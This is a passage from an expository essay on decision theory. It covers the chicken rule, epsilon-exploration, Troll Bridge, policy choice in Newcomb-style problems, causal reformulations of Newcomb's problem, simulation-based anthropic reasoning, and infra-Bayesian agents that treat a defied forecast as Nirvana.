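Benson-Tilsen thinks the chicken rule isn't "a wholly satisfactory solution", because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the more general question of when agents preserve their own properties over time. Earlier work on this question considered agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches positive results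 for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones. But replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't eliminate the five-and-ten problem.

### Taking every act now and then

EDT's usual formula can't evaluate an act that the agent is certain it won't do. If the agent has a little doubt, the formula gives an answer, but that answer may still be unreasonable. For example, the agent may think that it would take the ten only if its hardware had failed, and so expect other things to go wrong too if it did. This is called the cosmic ray problem.

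Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market, in which simple programs called traders bet on the claims and the prices serve as probabilities. A trader that bets badly loses money and so has less influence over the prices.

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes how such a market can mislead an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The agent looks up the prices of bets on what it will get if it takes each note. If it doesn't take a note, the bets on that note are void. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to bet that the five will pay $5 and the ten will pay nothing. The agent takes the five, so the trader is right about the five and its bets on the ten are void. The trader loses nothing and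 can make the same bets the next day. Other traders know better, but they don't have enough money to move the price.

This example shows that some logical inductors would fail, but not that all would. A reader replied that the agent would take the ten if the market had to respect ordinary logic and give probability 1 to everything it had already proved. But the reader also said the example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to learn them from experience.

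The usual solution, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent take each act with some small probability ε, whatever it expects from the act. When the agent explores by taking the ten, the trader's bets on the ten are settled and the trader loses its money. Garrabrant's agent eventually takes the ten on all but a small share of days, set by ε.

*Troll Bridge*, an essay by Abram Demski to which the next part returns, treats exploration as a relative of the chicken rule. *Troll Bridge* lists four rules, each close to the next:

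- If the agent can prove that it won't do an act, it does it.
- If the agent gives an act a probability of zero, it does it.
- If the agent gives an act a probability below ε, it does it.
- The agent does each act at random with probability ε.

Acting on low probabilities is a milder form of Bob's rule, with the threshold at ε instead of one half. It makes the agent unpredictable to itself without any outside source of chance. (Some infra-Bayesians argue that all these rules are special cases of a more general way of updating beliefs.)

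The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if it could, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

### What exploration costs

A consistent agent never has to carry out the chicken rule, so the rule never forces it into a bad action. Exploration can be dangerous because the agent actually carries it out. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and explores in one of every hundred would override its own judgement about ten times a day. If one of its options is disastrous, the agent will eventually take that option.

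Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an act may have different consequences when the agent does it at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants a guard who won't steal. She may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so when the agent explores, it finds that stealing is profitable. But if it then made stealing its normal practice, she would see this in its code and not hire it.

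Garrabrant gives a similar example based on Newcomb's problem. The agent keeps the note it takes and also gets a larger reward if a predictor expected it to take the five. The predictor is no better informed than the agent. To put numbers on this, suppose the reward is $100 multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the five, and that exploration leads the agent to take its less usual note 1 per cent of the time. If it normally takes the five, it gets

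$5 + 0.99 × $100 = $104

on a normal day. If it normally takes the ten, it gets

$10 + 0.01 × $100 = $11.

The agent nevertheless learns to take the ten. The predictor can't tell which days are for exploration, so its forecast on those days doesn't depend on which note the agent takes, and taking the ten always earns $5 more. The agent learns how changing its act on a single day affects its reward, but not how changing its policy would. Exploration has in effect taught it to reason like a causal decision theorist. If the predictor could foresee the exploration, randomly choosing the five would earn the larger reward, and the agent would learn to take the five.

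Without exploration, an agent may never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't take. If it does explore, it may learn something that is true of random actions and apply it to deliberate ones.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads the agent to choose badly. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, where crossing safely is worth 10 and going another way is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

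In the purely logical version, the agent compares proofs about the utility each act yields, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's system of arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing yields something better, so its system is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if crossing provably yields −10, it does yield −10. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing yields −10, and it doesn't cross.

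Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, but not to its decision. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe.

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, because it could accept a small risk. Suppose it is certain of everything it can prove. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and it doesn't cross if it gives not crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and it stays off the bridge if the values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero.

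1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose that it crosses.
2. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent doesn't cross.

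The argument still works if the explosion does almost no harm. Suppose the agent would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion, and a sensible observer would put the chance of one at 1 per cent. Crossing would then have an expected value of about 9.9 units. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, so it stays off the bridge and gives up those 9.9 units to avoid losing a millionth of one.

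If the agent's logic is consistent, the chicken rule never takes effect, and the bridge would hold if the agent crossed because it judged crossing to be better. The agent's belief keeps it from crossing, which is the only thing that could refute the belief, as in the five-and-ten problem. Here, though, the chicken rule helps create the belief. The rule guarantees that the agent can suppose without contradiction that it crosses, but the agent can explain this crossing only by supposing that the rule has taken effect.

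Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Demski reports that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then discover the argument and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs can also fail, because its random crossings all end badly. But if it starts out optimistic, it will keep crossing. Demski regards the reward learner's failure as a different problem because its pessimism depends on its initial expectations, whereas the logical agent's pessimism is inevitable.

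### Replies to Troll Bridge

One reader of *Troll Bridge* replied that the agent's reasoning is sane when put in ordinary words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

Demski answers with an example from chess. Suppose a player sees that she can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that she should therefore not make the sacrifice. He thinks she should judge the move before deciding what she can infer from it about herself. When pressed, he concedes that a player who already has reason to think that she makes such moves only on bad days should expect to play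 badly afterwards. But he doesn't think her reasoning makes sense if her only reason for thinking the move bad is that she would be a bad player if she made it.

This answer is strongest against the agent that uses probabilities. An agent that acts only on proofs would never take a calculated risk, so its crossing would be a sign that something had gone wrong, and Demski allows that this agent's reasoning may be sound. An agent that uses probabilities could cross as a reasonable gamble, so it has no independent reason to think that crossing would show it to be irrational.

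Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski compares the problem to cases in which EDT seems to confuse a symptom with a cause, such as a patient avoiding a drug because doctors give it to the sickest people. The agent likewise behaves as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept this and say that the agent does control whether arithmetic is consistent, in the only sense of control that matters to the theory, so the agent makes no mistake and the problem is unfair. Demski regards this as the crux of the dispute about proof-based agents.

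The agent might also avoid the problem by reasoning that it is generally sensible and crossing without looking for the proof that causes the problem. This would work only if the agent could recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it. Limits on its reasoning may not be enough by themselves. Löb's theorem in its usual form covers everything a system can prove, whereas a real agent can examine only some of the proofs, but logicians have also established a version for proofs of limited length. It implies, for example, that two programs will cooperate if each does so only when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that each has a large enough limit on proof length. One might instead expect that neither would find such a proof.

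Dropping the chicken rule because of Troll Bridge brings back spurious proofs, which Demski thinks are much more common than trolls. Judging conditional statements by the length of their proofs doesn't avoid this dilemma. Roughly, that approach trusts "if I did this, that would happen" when its proof is much shorter than any proof that the agent won't do it. Eisenstat devised the original mathematical form of Troll Bridge as an objection to this approach, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

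*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a different remedy, in which the agent evaluates taking the ten by working out what would happen to a copy of itself that has to take it. The copy does take the ten, so the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is false, and the agent doesn't need to defy predictions of itself. Benson-Tilsen agrees that reasoning about other programs gives correct values when the payoff depends only on the action, but he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

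Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has run the agent's original program. If the agent imagines changing only the copy that stands in front of the boxes, the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes looks better. To reach the answer that policy choice gives, the agent would also have to imagine changing the copy inside the predictor. It would first have to find everything in the world that depends on its program, which the search for proofs was supposed to do.

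## Choosing a policy, and restating that choice in causal terms

A predictor who has studied an agent's program or character knows her policy, meaning what she would do in each situation she might face. Her act follows from that policy, so some decision theorists conclude that she should choose a policy rather than each act separately. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she works out which policy looked best before she observed anything, then does what it prescribes for her current situation. Functional decision theory (FDT) is similar, but she also treats her choice as fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever something computes it, including inside a predictor's model of her.

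### A separate node for the policy

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both affect the payoff. They also match 99 times in 100 although neither causes the other, so the graph needs another node to explain the match. MacDermott and colleagues give each variable a second node for the rule that governs it. The rule that governs the agent's act is her policy, which affects the act directly and the prediction through the predictor's method.

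The theories differ over which node the agent should imagine setting. Under CDT she sets her act, which cuts the arrow from her policy to her act. The act then carries no information about the prediction, and taking both boxes looks better. Under EDT she cuts no arrows, so her act is evidence about her policy and therefore about the prediction. If she sets her policy instead of her act, she changes the payoff through both her act and the prediction. Her policy still affects the payoff through the prediction when the boxes are transparent, provided that she doesn't first take their contents as given.

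### When the transparent problem has an answer

Drescher's predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if she saw a full box, whereas a simpler predictor forecasts what she will actually do. The table compares the two predictors when each aims never to be wrong.

| If the million is there | If it is missing | Predictor forecasts her act itself | Predictor forecasts her act on seeing a full box |
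|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | right only if it fills the box: $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | right either way: $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | wrong either way | $0 |
| take both | take both | right only if it leaves the box empty: $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor forecasts the act itself, the agent's possible policies match the four response functions from the example with two buttons. An agent who takes one box only if the million is missing responds as Bob does, and makes every forecast false. If the predictor instead forecasts only what she would do on seeing a full box, each policy has a definite outcome. The predictor correctly foresees that the contrary agent would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. If the predictor errs once in a hundred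 times, the average payoffs, from the top of the table to the bottom, are $990,000, $990,010, $10,010 and $11,000.

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the causal graph. An accurate forecast of the act would have to depend on the act, but the act also depends on the forecast, because the agent can see it. The arrows would form a loop, which causal graphs don't allow. They propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the agent's policy and never directly on her act. A forecast of what she would do if she saw a full box meets this condition, since it concerns one part of her policy. They add that the difficulty isn't really about causation, because the contrary agent also falsifies the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99 per cent of the cases where she takes one box and empty in 99 per cent of the cases where she takes both.

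Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, keeps the forecast of the act itself and excludes agents whose dispositions make a correct prediction impossible. For an agent who would make either forecast come true, he assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. This also gives every remaining agent a definite outcome, but the policy of leaving the $1,000 only if the million is there now earns just $1,000. To get the million, an agent has to be willing to take only the box that could hold it, even when that box is empty.

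### Why not take both once the million is in view?

The main objection to choosing a policy, which followers of CDT and EDT share, is that an agent who sees the million can take both boxes, and nothing she does now will empty the full one.

If the predictor never errs, the objection describes something that can't happen, because an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one. If it errs once in a hundred times, one such agent in a hundred does see the million, and she leaves with the extra $1,000 too. An agent with the best policy sees the million 99 times in 100 and, as the objector rightly says, gives up $1,000 each time. The defender of policy choice replies that she would hardly ever have seen the million if she had been disposed to take the extra $1,000.

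MacDermott and colleagues put this reply in terms of prior commitment. Suppose that, before the prediction, someone offers a follower of CDT or EDT a binding commitment to leave the $1,000 if the million is there. She would accept, because it greatly raises her expected winnings. An agent who acts as she would have committed to act can expect the same winnings without needing the offer.

A follower of CDT or EDT can agree that commitments are valuable and still deny that she should act on one she never made. She can blame her inability to bind herself rather than her theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004, using a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but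 she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off accepting any given piece. So she accepts them all, gains 1 and loses 10. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple without the penalty.

This defence assumes what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle by comparing it with a defence of CDT in the Death in Damascus case, on which the traveller's troubles don't count against CDT because a coin that Death can't predict would remove them. A traveller with such a coin is in a different situation from one without it, just as an Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks. A theory can therefore still be faulted for its bad advice in the harder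 situation, even if it gives good advice in the easier one.

He accepts the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid these results. In one he describes, called committal decision theory, an agent ranks complete strategies by her initial beliefs and desires, then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier promise to do this. She still takes into account what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts after different observations.

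Choosing a policy in advance can also make an agent money where EDT would lose it. Meacham borrows an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Under EDT she always bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she is going to win, and lose $1 than $2 if she is going to lose. She therefore expects to lose $7 over the ten games. If she had chosen a policy before hearing any predictions, she would have bet on the Yankees every time, as CDT also recommends, and expected to gain $7.

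Meacham's argument removes an excuse for CDT and EDT, but it doesn't prove that policy choice is right, and he doesn't claim it does. He lists leaving the visible $1,000 as one counterintuitive result of his own rule. Another concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will drink if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go, even though she expects to drink.

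Meacham also considers the complaint that the agent should act on her present beliefs, not her initial ones. He answers that this assumes the standard theory is correct. That is a fair answer to the argument, but anyone who chooses by policy still has to say which beliefs count as initial. They might be the first beliefs the agent ever had, or the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence, and Meacham leaves this open. The choice can matter because a policy that looks best given one set of initial beliefs may look poor given another.

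### If the algorithm had a different output

A second objection applies to FDT in particular. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her algorithm had a different output, but there is no agreed account of what this means.

MacDermott and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code to show why it matters how an agent imagines changing her policy. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent imagines the code producing a different result only in her own machine, her twin's policy stays the same, and she should defect. If she imagines the code producing a different result everywhere, her twin's policy changes with hers, and she should cooperate. They call the dependence physical in the first case and logical in the second. They classify six theories by this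 distinction and by whether the agent takes her observations into account before she chooses ("updating").

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both | cooperate |
| EDT for policies, no updating | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT for policies, no updating | one box | one box | defect |
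| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

So an agent who chooses a policy without updating needs logical dependence only in the dilemma, because there her policy doesn't physically cause her twin's.

Physical effects are also easier to discover. Researchers could learn the effects of acts in Newcomb's problem by assigning acts at random to similar agents, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. They could learn the effects of policies by assigning policies at random, early enough for the predictor to take them into account. But no experiment could make a fixed program have a different output everywhere, because its output is a mathematical fact. MacDermott and colleagues think nobody can yet describe, even in principle, the method of discovery that Yudkowsky and Soares admit is missing.

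MacDermott and colleagues suggest EDT for policies as an adequate substitute for FDT. It requires only the correlations between policies and outcomes, and they think it disagrees with FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined. This avoids the objection, though it won't appeal to anyone who thinks a rational choice must be based on its effects.

Someone who wants to keep CDT could instead apply it to a different model of the situation. Three proposals do this by giving the agent a way to affect the prediction. (Infra-Bayesians translate such problems in another way, by adding an imaginary outcome of maximal value.)

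### Putting the decision inside the causal model

Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

He begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A device reads your intention at midnight, and if you have the intention, you get the money whether or not you later drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention.

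Spohn distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. He uses "decision" to mean the beliefs and desires that lead to the intention. Causal models of a choice usually include the act but leave out the decision. If you decide before midnight to drink, your decision causes both the device's reading and your drinking the next day. Deciding to drink has better effects than not deciding to, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. You count as having decided only if you have also ruled out reconsidering at noon.

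The same model fits Newcomb's problem if the agent's decision causes both her act and the prediction. Spohn calls this larger model reflexive, and he shows how to derive an ordinary model from it:

1. Begin with an arrow from the decision to the act and another from the decision to the prediction.
2. Remove the decision. The act and the prediction still match, so the smaller model needs an arrow between them.
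3. In an ordinary model nothing causes the act, because the agent is about to choose it. If the new arrow ran from the prediction to the act, this rule would delete it and the match would disappear.
4. Draw the arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came earlier.

With this arrow in place, CDT recommends one box. The arrow stands for the common cause that the smaller model leaves out, not for an effect on the past. Spohn can also keep a version of his old thesis that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her present acts. Such probabilities appear in the larger model but not in the smaller one, which determines what she should do.

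Spohn denies that this turns CDT into EDT, and uses smoking to explain why. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. A person with the desire should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the gene. Now suppose instead that the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person then wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. He counts a correlation between an act and something else as a reason only if the decision causes both.

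Whether Spohn is right about Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor detects. In an earlier model by Ellery Eells, some trait of the agent influences both her decision and the prediction, but her decision does not influence the prediction. Eells's argument that self-knowledge makes her act uninformative then applies, and she should take both boxes. Eells's model seems to fit an agent who first hears about the problem when she is already in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them.

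He admits this may be the weak part of his account. A commitment she never consciously formed looks more like the trait in Eells's model than like a decision. His argument is stronger in the toxin puzzle, where the midnight deadline ensures the decision comes first.

### Learning the link from experience

Stuart Armstrong's essay *ACDT* describes an agent who doesn't need to know why her act and the prediction match. She cuts the arrows that lead into her decision, as CDT requires, but she also considers graphs with extra arrows from her decision to other nodes, including past events. She finds which graph predicts best and applies CDT to it. If she has faced Newcomb's problem several times and tried both options, she finds that a graph with an arrow from her decision to the prediction is more accurate, so she takes one box.

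Armstrong's agent can also learn which arrows to leave out. In a problem called XOR blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter demanding $1,000 from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds:

- the rumour is false, and she will pay on getting the letter;
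- the rumour is true, and she will not pay.

Under EDT she pays, since paying would be good news about the house. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If she is someone who pays, she gets the letter when her house is sound and loses $1,000, while someone who refuses gets it when her house is infested, which would have happened anyway. With enough experience, Armstrong's agent learns that her decision is linked to whether the letter arrives and not to whether there are termites, and she refuses to pay.

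This method avoids the question of what it would mean for an algorithm to have a different output, but it needs a lot of evidence. That evidence must come from choices the predictor foresaw, because unpredictable exploration would hide the link, as in Garrabrant's example. The agent can't learn anything directly from a problem she faces only once, or from one whose outcome she never sees. She also doesn't assume at first that what happens to similar agents is evidence about her own case. Armstrong suggests giving her suitable priors, such as an expectation that an arrow exists whenever she has good evidence of an accurate predictor, but this leaves much of the problem to whoever chooses the priors.

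Extra arrows don't replace the choice of a policy. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin comes up tails, Armstrong's agent doesn't normally pay, because she makes her decision only if the coin lands tails and the $10,000 exists only if it lands heads. Armstrong says the natural solution is to draw the extra arrows from her policy or her code, and then she pays.

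Armstrong expects his original agent to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranger from the desert only if he predicts that she will give him $100 when they reach town. This may be too optimistic, because once she is in town she knows that he has rescued her, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can see the million. Even if her causal model has an arrow from her decision to his prediction, it gives her no reason to pay unless she sets that knowledge aside.

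### Suspecting that one is the simulation

A predictor might forecast an agent's act by simulating her. If she can't tell whether she is the simulation, then as far as she knows, her act might cause the prediction. This idea goes back at least to 2005. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far it can reconcile CDT with the policy that looks best in advance.

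Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends it. The calculation assumes that she would care about the real agent's money even if she were the simulation.

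A less accurate predictor can work in the same way. Suppose it tosses a coin. On heads, it doesn't simulate her and fills the box with a probability of 50 per cent. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. If she takes one box, it is full half the time on heads and always on tails, so the overall chance that it is full is 75 per cent. If she takes both, the chance is 25 per cent. The predictor is therefore right 75 per cent of the time, and the policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

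Now she has to decide how likely she is to be in each of three situations. Philosophers disagree about such cases, most famously in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice and she can't tell the wakings apart. "Halfers" keep the probability of each side of the coin at a half and divide it among the copies of the agent that exist if the coin lands that way. "Thirders" give each situation a probability in proportion to the expected number of copies of her in it.

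| Situation | Halfer | Thirder | Effect of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is real | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, and she is real | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, and she is the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

A halfer expects to gain $249,250 by taking one box and a thirder expects to gain about $332,667, so both take one box. If the large prize is only $2,500, they disagree. A thirder still expects to gain about $167 by taking one box, but a halfer expects to lose $125 and takes both, even though the policy of taking one box is worth $1,875 and the policy of taking both is worth $1,625. In general, taking one box is the better policy if the large prize is more than twice the small one. A thirder takes one box under the same condition, but a halfer does so only if the large prize is more than three times the small one.

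The same reasoning can give an agent a causal reason to leave money that she can see. Suppose that the predictor simulates her looking at a box containing $1 million, and fills the real box only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 beside it. If she expects to leave the $1,000, two copies of her will see a full box, and by thirding she is equally likely to be either. If she is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 gains the real agent $999,000, since the real agent would otherwise find an empty box and take the $1,000. If she is the real agent, leaving it loses her $1,000. Now suppose she instead expects to take both boxes whenever she sees the million. Then only a simulation will ever see it, so on seeing it she should conclude that she is simulated and leave the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 is therefore not ratifiable, while leaving it is.

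In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that if only exact copies of an agent depend on her policy, and she assigns probabilities by thirding and uses CDT, then the best policy is always ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors, twins and other parties whose behaviour depends on her policy in more complicated ways. Given suitable beliefs about where she might be, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its overall expected value. The best policy always meets this condition, but worse ones can too.

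Their own example shows how much worse. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to stop her remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

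1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, as a thirder, gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Three of her policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, worth about 2.08; cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, worth about 1.68; and cooperating about 88 per cent of the time, worth about 2.19. Of all the policies she could have, the third is the best and the second is the worst. If she revised her forecast of how often she would cooperate in small steps, she would move away from 36 per cent and end at either zero or 88 per cent, depending on where she started.

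The extended result requires the other parties' behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. If it is continuous but not smooth, Cooper and colleagues can still approximate the problem with more and more simulations, and the best policy of the original problem is a limit of policies that CDT allows in the approximations. The approach can fail if the behaviour jumps, as when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's chance of taking one box is above some threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for at least one problem with a jump, CDT can't support the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about where the agent is. Beliefs are reasonable in this sense if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, thinks that her act influences what that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that never arise. The approach can also fail if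 the other parties' random choices are correlated, and CDT in this form works poorly for agents who can't randomise.

If the predictor doesn't run simulations, it is unclear why an agent should think she might be one. The predictor might have read her genes or given her a questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with anything that is bound to act as she does, whatever it is made of. Their most general rule doesn't mention simulations, and weights each party she might be by how strongly its behaviour responds to her policy. In a variant of the twins' problem, one way of applying the rule gives Dorothea a 5/6 chance of being Theodora. This is hard to regard as an ordinary belief about who she is, especially since the rule allows infinitely many other sets of weights for the same problem, all of which make the same policies ratifiable.

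## Counting a defied forecast as the best outcome

An agent that thinks it might be a simulation can suppose that its act influences a prediction already made. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who set out infra-Bayesianism in 2020, reach a similar result without requiring the agent to think it might be a simulation. Their agent allows that the predictor may have forecast anything, plans for the worst case, and counts falsifying a forecast as the best possible outcome. A falsified forecast is therefore never the worst case, so the agent plans only for correct forecasts.

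### Hypotheses that leave things open

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and gradually learns which one is right. The method can fail badly if none of them is right. The agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so they must all be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent and may contain things more complex still. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy says none of the hypotheses is ever right when something in the world predicts the agent. If the agent could predict its predictor, it could work out the forecast about itself and do the opposite.

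An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose the agent observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which every second digit is 0. The hypothesis that specifies only this is the set of all probability distributions under which those digits are certain to be 0. The other digits are random under some of these distributions, all 1 under others, and follow a pattern that no program could compute under still others. A Bayesian would have to average the distributions into one, which would give a probability for every digit. The infra-Bayesian keeps the whole set and values a policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set.

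This sounds like advice to live in fear of meteors. But the agent also gives ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses, and takes the worst case only within each one. If wᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, the value of a policy is

Σ wᵢ × (lowest expected payoff that hypothesis i allows for the policy).

Suppose an agent is choosing between two slot machines. It gives 95 per cent credence to a hypothesis on which they pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, and 5 per cent to one on which anything could happen, including a meteor strike worth 0. The machines are then worth 0.57 and 0.38, so the agent plays the first, as it would have done without the meteor. A hypothesis on which the agent is doomed whatever it does lowers the value of every option by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one is best.

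### Giving each forecast its own environment

An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions, whereas a predictor responds to its policy. Kosoy and Appel turn a problem of the second kind into a set of environments of the first kind:

1. List every policy the agent could have.
2. For each policy, write an environment in which the predictor has forecast that policy and acted on the forecast. The forecast is now a fixed part of the environment, which responds only to actions.
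3. Add a rule that if the agent ever departs from the forecast policy, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of infinite value.
4. Put all these environments into one set, and judge each policy by the worst of them.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor needs two environments.

| | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
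| Agent two-boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Planning for the worst wouldn't have been enough without Nirvana. With the usual payoffs in the other two cells, the worst cases would be $0 and $1,000, and the agent would take both boxes. (The buyer of the two $1 boxes who judged each option by its worst case was in this position, since he had no Nirvana to rule out mistaken forecasts.)

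Kosoy points out on AXRP that the agent will never observe anything that contradicts the infinite value, odd as it is to assign one in a problem about a box of money. If the predictor is always right, the agent never falsifies a forecast, so it never finds out that Nirvana doesn't follow.

The agent can also model a predictor that errs once in a hundred times, by adding the error between the forecast and the filling of the box. The box then has a 99 per cent chance of being full in the environment with one-boxing written into it, and a 1 per cent chance in the one with two-boxing. Departing from the written policy still leads to Nirvana, but an error in filling the box doesn't. The worst-case expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under policy choice.

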